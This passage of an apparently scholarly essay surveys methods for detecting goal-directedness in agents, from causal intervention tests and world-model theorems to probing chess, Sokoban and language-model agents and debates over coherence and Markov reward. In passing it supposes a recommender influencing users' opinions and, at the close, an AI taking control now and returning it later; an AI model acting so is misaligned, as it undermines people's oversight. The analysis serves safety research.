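To run these experiments, someone must first guess which act and which outcome to test. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, and they propose a procedure meant to find the acts and outcomes as well as test them.

Their mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right (*D*), ends up on one of the outer squares (*X*), and gets cheese or doesn't (*U*). The ice lets it go where it chose with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise sends it the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting cheese is

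$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

*D*, *X* and *U* take new values on every run. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of them, which specifies how its value comes about. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of *X* contains *p*, and the mechanism of *U* contains *q*. We can interfere with a variable on a single run or with its mechanism. If we move the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into its habits, the mouse has no way to know, and we learn nothing from its mistake. If we change *q*, the cheese is in a different place on most runs from then on, and the mouse has time to learn.

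| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The last row is a useful check because a mouse with the reflex "go where the cheese usually is" would go left, while one that takes the ice into account would go right.

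The procedure has three steps:

1. Take each pair of variables, mechanisms included. Hold all the other variables fixed, vary one of the pair, and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. The result is a *mechanised causal graph*.
2. Look at each arrow from one mechanism to another, say from the mechanism of *W* to that of *V*. Check whether the response remains when nothing depends on *W* any more, and whether it disappears when nothing depends on *V*. If both are true, mark the arrow as *terminal*.
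3. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a matter of chance.

As the table shows, changing either *p* or *q* can change the mouse's policy, so the mechanisms of position and cheese both have arrows to the policy. To check the arrow from position, we make the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese, and this arrow isn't terminal.

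Nothing in the model depends on the cheese, so there are no effects to cut off, and the mouse's response to *q* passes the first check automatically. For the second check, we make the mouse's position random regardless of what the mouse chooses. The mouse then has no reason to respond to *q* either, as the check requires, so the arrow from cheese is terminal. *D* is therefore a decision, *U* is its utility and *X* is a chance variable.

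This procedure tells means from ends by removing the connection between them. It improves on maximum entropy goal-directedness, which always scores a fully described intermediate state at least as high as the final one. The work with rats used similar interventions. Making the pellets sickening changed their value, and giving free pellets until Δ*P* reached zero made pellets independent of pressing.

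Kenton and colleagues also claim an advantage over Orseau's comparison of agents and devices. A single choice between left and right is already so simple that referring to a goal can't shorten its description, but the mouse may still change its choice when the ice changes.

### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally after every change, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend in any way they choose on the variables that influence it. Real animals often break the first assumption. If an overtrained rat keeps pressing for food it dislikes, the procedure would draw no arrow from the value of the food to the pressing, even though the rat learned to press because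 of the food.

The diagram must also have a suitable shape. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the procedure identifies them as one agent. If each of two agents can affect only the other's success, the procedure may fail to identify one of them as an agent.

The procedure also doesn't determine which variables the experimenter should include. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the result will be that the mouse wants to be in a certain position. If we include the cheese but leave out the mouse's choice, the result will be that the mouse's position is a decision. Both results are correct for the variables included.

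Someone must also choose which variables count as mechanisms, and MacDermott and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary. They describe a mouse with the same causal structure, but with an ordinary variable in the role of a mechanism. Kenton's procedure finds an agent in one version and not in the other, although they are essentially the same model. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their own measure on ordinary causal diagrams. The objection is a good one against the formal definition, but it matters less for the experiments, because anyone planning one already has to decide which changes the animal will have time to learn about.

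In some AI programs, the agents and goals we find depend on how much detail the model includes. In *actor–critic* learning, a critic like the one in the CoinRun program rates each possible action, and another part, the actor, uses those ratings to choose. Suppose we change how actions affect the world. The critic responds, because its utility is the accuracy of its ratings. The actor doesn't respond if the ratings stay fixed, because its utility is the rating of the action it chooses. If we model both parts, we find two agents, neither of which has reward as its utility. If we model the whole program as one unit, we find a single agent whose utility is reward.

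Kenton and colleagues point out that an analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward, which is false in any sense that would matter to its user.

### How well and how quickly a system adapts

The procedure classifies each variable as either a decision or not. MacDermott and colleagues object to this too, and prefer a continuous measure. But experiments that change the consequences can also give graded results.

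In an essay for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest recording how quickly a system adapts and how well it performs afterwards. They also suggest counting the kinds of change it can cope with, both in its surroundings and in what it is supposed to achieve.

One measure of performance is *regret*, the amount by which a system falls short of the best it could have done. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, as in the second row of the table. The best policy now gets cheese with probability 0.70. A mouse that keeps choosing right gets it with probability 0.30, so its regret is 0.40. If it learns to choose left in 80% of runs, its chance is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62, and its regret falls to 0.08. The number of runs it needs to reach that level measures how quickly it learns. After a hundred trials, all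 of Hershberger's chicks except the one that learned to sidestep would have high regret.

### Adaptation by training and after training

A system may adapt too slowly for an experiment to detect, or may depend on something else to adapt it. The same essay borrows Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, and by learning from others. A person responds to cold by putting on a coat, while a species may respond by growing thicker fur over many generations, without any single animal having to respond.

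Training an AI system resembles the slower kind, so Kenton and colleagues treat the training process, not the frozen policy, as the agent. The test is therefore useful to someone who wants to know what a training process rewards, as long as they can train the program again in a changed world.

Kenton and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends content. To stop it from pushing people towards extreme views, its designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of each person's *original* opinions. The system's policy can still depend on how people's opinions change, although an earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change them. If the designers built the model from records of past clicks, those records depend on how people's opinions changed when they saw the content. If people had reacted differently, the model would have predicted different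 clicks, and training would have produced a different policy.

They say this dependence can be read as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way. This seems weaker evidence than the mouse's change of direction, because the policy depends on people's reactions through old data and might have changed in the same way even if its own recommendations never altered anyone's opinion.

A language-model agent can also change its plans after training, but whether its *policy* adapts depends partly on how "policy" is defined. If the policy is the complete rule that maps everything the agent has read to its next action, it is fixed when the weights are fixed, but a new sentence in the instructions can change the policy if the term means the rule the agent follows on a task after reading them. The definition doesn't affect what the agent does, so it is better to ask which changes the agent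 responds to when it has information about them.

Experiments on people show how to make sure of that. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals* describes a task in which people learn that tilting a vending machine left produces one item and tilting it right produces another. They must answer six questions in a row correctly before they can go on. The experimenters then tell them that one item is now worth fewer credits, and let them tilt the machine freely without seeing what comes out. As with the rats, people who favour the more valuable item must be using what they learned about the two actions.

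The same design would work for a software agent that has learned that one command produces a chart and another produces a table. We could check that it has learned this, tell it that the client can no longer open charts, then hide the results and see which command it uses. If it stops making charts, this is some evidence that it was making them for the client.

But Heyes and Dickinson's point about evolution also applies to training. A model that has read many conversations in which people drop unwanted work may have learned to do the same whenever a sentence sounds like a cancellation. A test would be more informative if it used an unusual fact from which the agent had to work out that the chart is useless. It would be better still if it included a case where a similar-sounding fact leaves the chart as useful as before, because an agent that cares about the client should then keep making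 it.

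## Looking inside a system for anticipated outcomes

A software agent that stops making charts once its client can't open them behaves as if it had anticipated what the charts would achieve. To find out whether it did, we have to look inside it. The strongest claim in the first section was that a system represents an outcome and acts on that representation.

To support that claim, we would need to find information inside the system about what its possible actions would lead to, and something that ranks those outcomes. We would also need evidence that the system uses both when it chooses, because a mouse might know the layout of the corridor and prefer eating cheese to going hungry, yet still turn left by reflex whenever it smells cheese on the left.

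### What a competent agent must have learned

For some agents, we can prove that the information is there without opening them up. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The proof makes these assumptions:

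- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always sees which state it is in, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

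Suppose we want to know how likely a robot's push is to open a sticky door. We tell the robot to bet on whether the door will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times in ten pushes, and then to push it ten times. The robot achieves its goal if it wins the bet. Then we repeat the instruction with different values of *r*.

If each push works with probability 0.7, the chance of at most six openings in ten pushes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than *r*" up to *r* = 6 and switches to "at most *r*" at *r* = 7. An observer who sees only the bets can conclude that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the range narrows to 0.694–0.704. By doing this for every combination of state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct the full table of probabilities.

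An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, so its bets tell us less. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.7, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Depth of goals | Agent with δ = 0.1 | Agent with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
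| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have learned a fairly accurate model if it does so on long enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the estimate of an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 could be off by nearly five times the true probability, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

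The theorem also doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. To pick the better of two doors, the agent only needs to know which is more likely to open. It would make the same choice with chances of 0.9 and 0.8 as with 0.02 and 0.01. The mouse's run in the corridor ends after one step, so its success doesn't prove that it has a world model.

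Real agents are unlikely to be competent at every goal up to some depth. When Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the guarantee didn't apply. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) instead assumes competence only at particular goals, whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition, such as the door opening. Competence at those goals supports a guarantee about that transition, however badly the agent does at other goals.

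### Recoverable information and used information

A machine could choose its actions by looking them up in a gigantic table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. We could recover all the transition probabilities by watching the machine and using the betting method, but the machine would never predict anything, because whoever compiled the table would have done the predicting. Richens and colleagues themselves say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

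In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues criticise this theorem on similar grounds. They argue that the proof shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and that such a policy could take the same action in every state.

The recovered model describes the real environment, not necessarily what the agent believes. An agent with accurate beliefs may plan so badly that the method recovers little of what it knows. If we assume instead that the agent is competent according to its own world model, the method recovers that model, including its mistakes. For Levine's delivery drone, we would recover the map that labels a highway as the destination.

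The method also requires the observer to know the goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from the world model and infers the goal. For an observer who knows neither, many combinations of goal and world model fit the same behaviour, as McGregor and colleagues described. So the theorem gives us a reason to expect that a capable general agent contains information about outcomes, but we need other evidence to tell how the agent ranks those outcomes and whether it uses the information.

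### Look-ahead in chess

In an artificial neural network, we can read and change everything that happens between input and output. The network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called *activations*. These depend on the input, while the network's *weights* are set during training and stay the same for every input. A *probe* is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something, such as the position of a goal, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations probably contain that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

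Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which picks a move after processing the board once. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight.

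To test this, the researchers changed a detail of the board that affected the best move and ran the network on the changed board. They then copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the activations for the square of White's second move, at a middle layer, reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square would on average have lowered it only to about 37%.

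"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes a connection in the network that often carries information from the square of White's second move to the square of White's first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the strength of this connection to zero had an effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. A probe trained on the network's internal activations predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

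The interventions changed the network's behaviour, so it uses information about a later move to choose the present one. This doesn't yet show that it ranks outcomes, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does consider alternative sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

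A system can also look ahead correctly and then do something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, since interventions on the squares of future moves affected the odds of the right move. But the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves over the sacrifices the puzzles often required.

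The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. The network therefore had information about the winning line and could usually rank the two positions correctly when given them, but it still chose the wrong move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken the preference for safety, the network played the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. So even when researchers find look-ahead inside an AI system, the system may not act on it.

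### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in world model. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. These conditions are close to the requirements for the strongest claim.

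For each square, the researchers trained a small probe to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did much better than similar ones that saw only the board, which suggests that the network had computed the answer rather than the probes. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network began with an appealing route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This looks like evaluation, although the evidence for it comes from inspecting examples. The researchers could also make the agent form and carry out different plans by changing these representations.

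Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan from a similar network without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each with one activation for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these store routes. For example, a high activation for a square in a "right" channel for boxes means the agent will push a box right from that square.

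The researchers erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The difference wasn't only because there were more route channels, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%. When the researchers edited the channels for box and agent movements to favour a different move, the agent made that move in 88.1% of cases.

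The weights show that the network builds a plan by extending routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Of all the evidence from trained networks, this comes closest to supporting the strongest claim. The weights contain part of a model of what each move does, the targets determine where routes should end, and editing the routes changes what the agent does. The ranking is crude, because the network mostly keeps routes that work, and nobody has found a number in it that could serve as the utility of an outcome. Still, this is enough to say that the network compares possible futures and acts on the comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues also strengthened the weights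 that extend routes, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. They could hardly have done this without understanding at least part of how it plans.

### A language model in a grid

Language models also seem to select some outputs before producing the words that lead up to them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which models did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. In one of these studies, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

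Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model received each grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It wrote some reasoning before each move.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect if it were trying to reach the goal but found some grids difficult. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. In another test, a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to collect a key, which it did successfully every time before reaching the goal.

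The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs. Of its moves that weren't on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. On an open grid, about half of all random moves would bring the model closer to any given cell, so the 75% is less striking than it sounds. In a third layout, with two equally short paths, the model picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training led the model to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the cause is similar to the one behind the CoinRun researchers' key collector, except that here the written instructions also stated the goal.

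To see what information the model had about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations just before it began to reason. Given the activations and a cell's coordinates, each probe classified the cell as a wall, the goal, the model's own position or empty. A nonlinear probe was right for up to 75.7% of cells, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. However, the nonlinear probe may have computed some of this information itself. Comparing the results with those from a randomly initialised model, as the chess study did, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

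The decoded maps were blurred. The probe usually marked the right cell as the goal, but it also marked several neighboring cells and often missed walls. Its best guess for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

A model with a wrong map could make a wrong move and still be heading for where that map places the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore checked whether each move was right for the real grid, for the decoded map, or for both.

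| Grids | Moves right for the real grid | Moves right for the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were right for the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Mazes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over all grid sizes, 82.5% of all moves and 57.9% of the mistaken moves were right for the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

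This is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often be right on some other map, even one unrelated to the model. In the mazes, where fewer moves are right, the decoded map accounts for a smaller share of the mistakes, 37.4%. The real grid also predicts 86.9% of the model's moves on average, slightly more than the decoded map does. We would expect the opposite if the model acted on the decoded map.

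Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as right.

After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The researchers also trained a probe to predict up to ten moves at once, so that it couldn't use its earlier guesses to make later ones. Before the model reasoned, this probe got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard because paths often continue in the same direction for several steps, but the result still suggests that the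 model has some information about where it is going before it starts to write.

### When changing the activations changes nothing

The interventions on GPT-OSS-20B gave a different result from those in chess and Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids in which the goal or the model's position differed and no move was right for both. Then they copied activations from a run on one grid into a run on the other. When they did this at a single layer, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 runs, even when they intervened at the places in the text where the probes had found the map.

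Copying the activations at all layers at once did change the move, both for the text of the grid and just before the answer. This shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence about the decoded map. Replacing the activations for the grid at every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. Replacing the activations just before the answer may only copy a decision the model has already made.

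Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread over many layers. It may also matter that the model can reread the text of the grid while it reasons, because the original information is still available if someone falsifies one copy. So the failure doesn't rule out that the model uses an internal map, but the probes alone don't show that it does. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open challenge.

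### One goal, many mechanisms

Even a successful intervention is evidence only about the system it was performed on. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by very different mechanisms, and that one system may contain several such mechanisms. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*. One robot might reach its dock by following a radio signal and another by using a map, so a probe for "heading to the dock" that works on the first could fail on the second.

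The objection is serious for anyone who wants a general detector of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard direct it at a 2024 proposal by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained classifiers on model activations to tell whether a model is goal-directed. The objection matters less to someone who wants to know how one system works. Similar systems may also use similar mechanisms. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of route channels in four other separately trained networks, although all had the same design.

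Rajcic and Søgaard support the objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups were in different places. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither a linear nor a nonlinear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly.

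The experiment seems to show something narrower. A network's weights determine everything it does. If the two sets of networks sort points differently, running each on a few test points would reveal the difference, so the information must be in the weights and the classifier failed to extract it. If they sort points the same way, there was no difference to find. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault, but they doubt it because both kinds of classifier failed.

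Raw weights are also hard to compare because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes. A network with ten hidden units can therefore be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent ways. A classifier given a thousand networks, each with its own arrangement, may find no pattern even if they all do the same thing.

The probes in the chess, Sokoban and grid studies avoid this difficulty. Researchers train them on the activations of one network as it processes many inputs, so each unit stays in the same place throughout. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether we can find representations of outcomes in a large model's activations, but it is a reason not to expect a probe from one model to work on another. Richens and colleagues add that even within one model, a probe may need retraining after the weights change.

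The tasks also differ from goal pursuit in the sense used here. A network that sorts points takes no actions that lead to later states, so its "goal" is only what it was trained to compute.

### Goals that depend on the surroundings

*Externalism* is the view that a system's goal depends partly on its surroundings. It underlies the earlier example of the mouse looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also give the example of an astronaut who thinks she is travelling to the Evening Star. An astronomer tells her that she is going to Venus. The astronomer is right, because the Evening Star is Venus, but no one could discover this by examining the astronaut's brain.

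This limits what we can learn from internals alone. Taufeeque and colleagues could label a channel "box moves right" only because they compared its activations with what boxes did on the board. Without the board, they would have had only a grid of numbers. As with the mouse, though, a system's internals are the better guide to what it will do. If someone gave the astronaut false coordinates for the Evening Star, she would steer by them and miss Venus.

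### Tracking progress without a picture of the goal

A system might also represent something other than the outcome it reaches. In 2024, Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues published a study of mouse neurons that track the animal's progress towards a goal. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the mice learn a general structure for the task, and their brains encode how far along they are at each step. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, so researchers who search for the goal itself may find nothing.

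A signal that tracks how close a mouse is to some cheese doesn't specify where the cheese is, because the same signal could serve for cheese at either end of the corridor. Something else has to make the signal rise when the mouse walks towards this piece of cheese and not when it walks away. It could be a memory of the place or a smell that grows stronger. If it is a memory, the mouse has information about an outcome it hasn't reached, though not in the neurons that track progress. A mouse that is only following a smell may have no such information.

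Arghal and colleagues found a similar quantity in GPT-OSS-20B. Their probes estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of about three steps. A low estimate could mean the model is near the goal it was given or near a useless key, so an investigator would have to move each one separately and see which move changes the estimate.

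## Behaviour that is not aimed at a future state

Every test so far depends on identifying an outcome the system is aiming for, but some purposeful behaviour doesn't seem to be aimed at one. A person who keeps a promise or goes dancing isn't obviously trying to bring about a particular state of the world. We could include these cases by letting a goal rank whole trajectories, so that what happens along the way counts as well as the final state. But if any ranking of trajectories can be a goal, every system pursues one, and saying that a system has a goal no longer distinguishes it from other systems.

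### A goal for a robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah (2018) gives a recipe for such a goal in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take a system whose policy leaves nothing to chance, and let *h* be the history of everything that has happened so far. The utility of taking action *a* next is

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

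and the utility of a trajectory is the sum over its steps. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Over 100 steps it scores 100, and a robot that did anything else at any point would score less. The twitching robot is therefore a perfect maximiser, although few people would say that it wants anything. McGregor and colleagues reached a similar result by attributing strange beliefs to a system. Here all the robot's beliefs can be correct, because the goal alone is enough to make the behaviour optimal.

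The recipe needs a small repair if the robot's behaviour affects how long it runs. Suppose its tenth twitch will pull out its plug, ending the run with a score of 10. A robot that kept still on the tenth step and twitched on the next 90 would score 99. The repair is to award nothing after the first departure from the policy, so the second robot scores 9.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* explains that the twitching robot's utility function assigns 1 to whatever its actual twitches lead to and 0 to anything else. Having this utility function is different from wanting to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would protect its plug and might look for a spare battery, whereas the robot in the example just twitches.

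Shah was replying to *coherence arguments*, according to which a system will sometimes do worse than it could have, by its own standards, unless it maximises expected utility. A standard example is a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. After 100 swaps they have the original pizza and a dollar less. This is self-defeating if they care only about their pizza and their money. But Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, points out that they may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case they have spent the dollar on entertainment. Any behaviour is consistent with some preference about trajectories, so coherence arguments can rule behaviour out only if preferences are restricted in some way, for example to future states.

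AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that we should judge coherence by what a system actually cares about. If it cares about several things, it will get more of them by weighing them consistently, so there is some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This seems right, but it assumes that the system cares about something, and Shah argued that no coherence argument establishes that.

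Another reply, from *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that a system will at least seem goal-directed to someone if it is useful for that person to model it as a maximiser. This is hardly useful for the twitching robot, because we would have to write down its policy before we could write down its utility function. This suggests it is reasonable to count a goal about trajectories only if we can state it without listing the behaviour and can use it to make predictions that could turn out wrong. "Keep to the same side of every corridor" meets both conditions, even though it isn't about where the system ends up.

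### A task that no reward on states and actions captures

A stricter approach is to score each state or action regardless of what happened before. This is standard in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical reward. A *Markov reward* depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are tasks no such reward can capture.

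Their main example needs only two states, and this version relabels the actions and adds a story. A hospital robot alternates between corridor 1 and corridor 2, and in each it can keep left or keep right. The staff want it to use the same side in both, so that they know where to walk, but they don't mind which side. They therefore accept the policies LL and RR and reject LR and RL, where the first letter is the side used in corridor 1 and the second is the side used in corridor 2.

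Let *r*₁(L) be the reward for keeping left in corridor 1, and so on. Each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the robot starts in corridor 1, the value of LR is

$$V(LR) = r_1(L) + \gamma r_2(R) + \gamma^2 r_1(L) + \dots = \frac{r_1(L) + \gamma\, r_2(R)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The other values have the same form. Each of the four rewards appears once in LL and RR taken together, and once, with the same weight, in LR and RL. Therefore

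$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

If LL and RR are both optimal, with value *v*, the values of the two mixed policies add up to 2*v*. Neither can exceed *v*, so both must equal *v*, and the mixed policies are optimal too. Even if LL and RR have different values, they can't both be better than both mixed policies, because the two pairs of values have the same sum.

Abel and colleagues give a more general argument that also covers worlds where the robot's choices affect where it goes next. If left and right are both optimal in corridor 1, and both are optimal in corridor 2, every combination is optimal. A Markov reward therefore can't make the best choice in one corridor depend on which of two equally good choices the robot makes in the other. A ranking of the robot's final positions can't do this either, because the robot ends up in the same corridor whichever side it used.

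Such tasks aren't rare, at least in small worlds. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, typically in worlds with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no such reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike.

The hospital task is easy to express as a reward if the state also records which side the robot used last. We give a reward of 1 whenever the robot stays on the same side, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, LL and RR earn nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of 9. LR and RL change sides every time and earn 0. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that *reward machines*, which add this kind of memory, can express the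 example. So can *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences, such as "always left or always right". But linear temporal logic can't express some other policy orderings that Markov rewards can.

We can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that we can characterise any set of deterministic policies with some combination of rewards. In the hospital, one score could add a point for keeping left in corridor 1 and subtract a point for keeping left in corridor 2, and a second score could do the reverse. On each round trip, LL and RR get zero on both scores, but each mixed policy gets −1 on one of them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reconsiders the example by starting from preferences over whole sequences of states and actions.

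Adding memory lets the account include goals about trajectories again. One bit is enough for the hospital robot, but a reward that could depend in any way on the last 20 choices between left and right would have to distinguish 1,048,576 histories. With unlimited memory, we can use Shah's recipe again. So we need to limit which histories matter, and the theorem shows only that we can't exclude all of them.

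Abel and colleagues give another example, which memory can't fix because it concerns what a system would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose the staff want a robot that would stop if someone shouted, but nobody in the building ever shouts. A robot that would stop and one that wouldn't follow identical trajectories and earn the same rewards, so even a ranking of trajectories can't favour one over the other.

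### Which purposes we can restate as future states

Byrnes says that a system has a preference about future states if it chooses between two courses of action by considering only the world after the action is finished, and usually long after. Other kinds of preference can also depend on what happens during the action. A preference about the world in both 3000 and 4000 is still about future states, as long as both dates come after the action.

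The goal of maintaining a condition indefinitely is fairly easy to restate in terms of future states. "The room is at 20°C" describes a state, but we have to require it at every moment, not just one. If we judged a controller only by the temperature at midnight on New Year's Eve, it could let the pipes freeze and heat the room only in the last few hours. Byrnes similarly contrasts "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI system could achieve the second by taking control now and handing it back much later.

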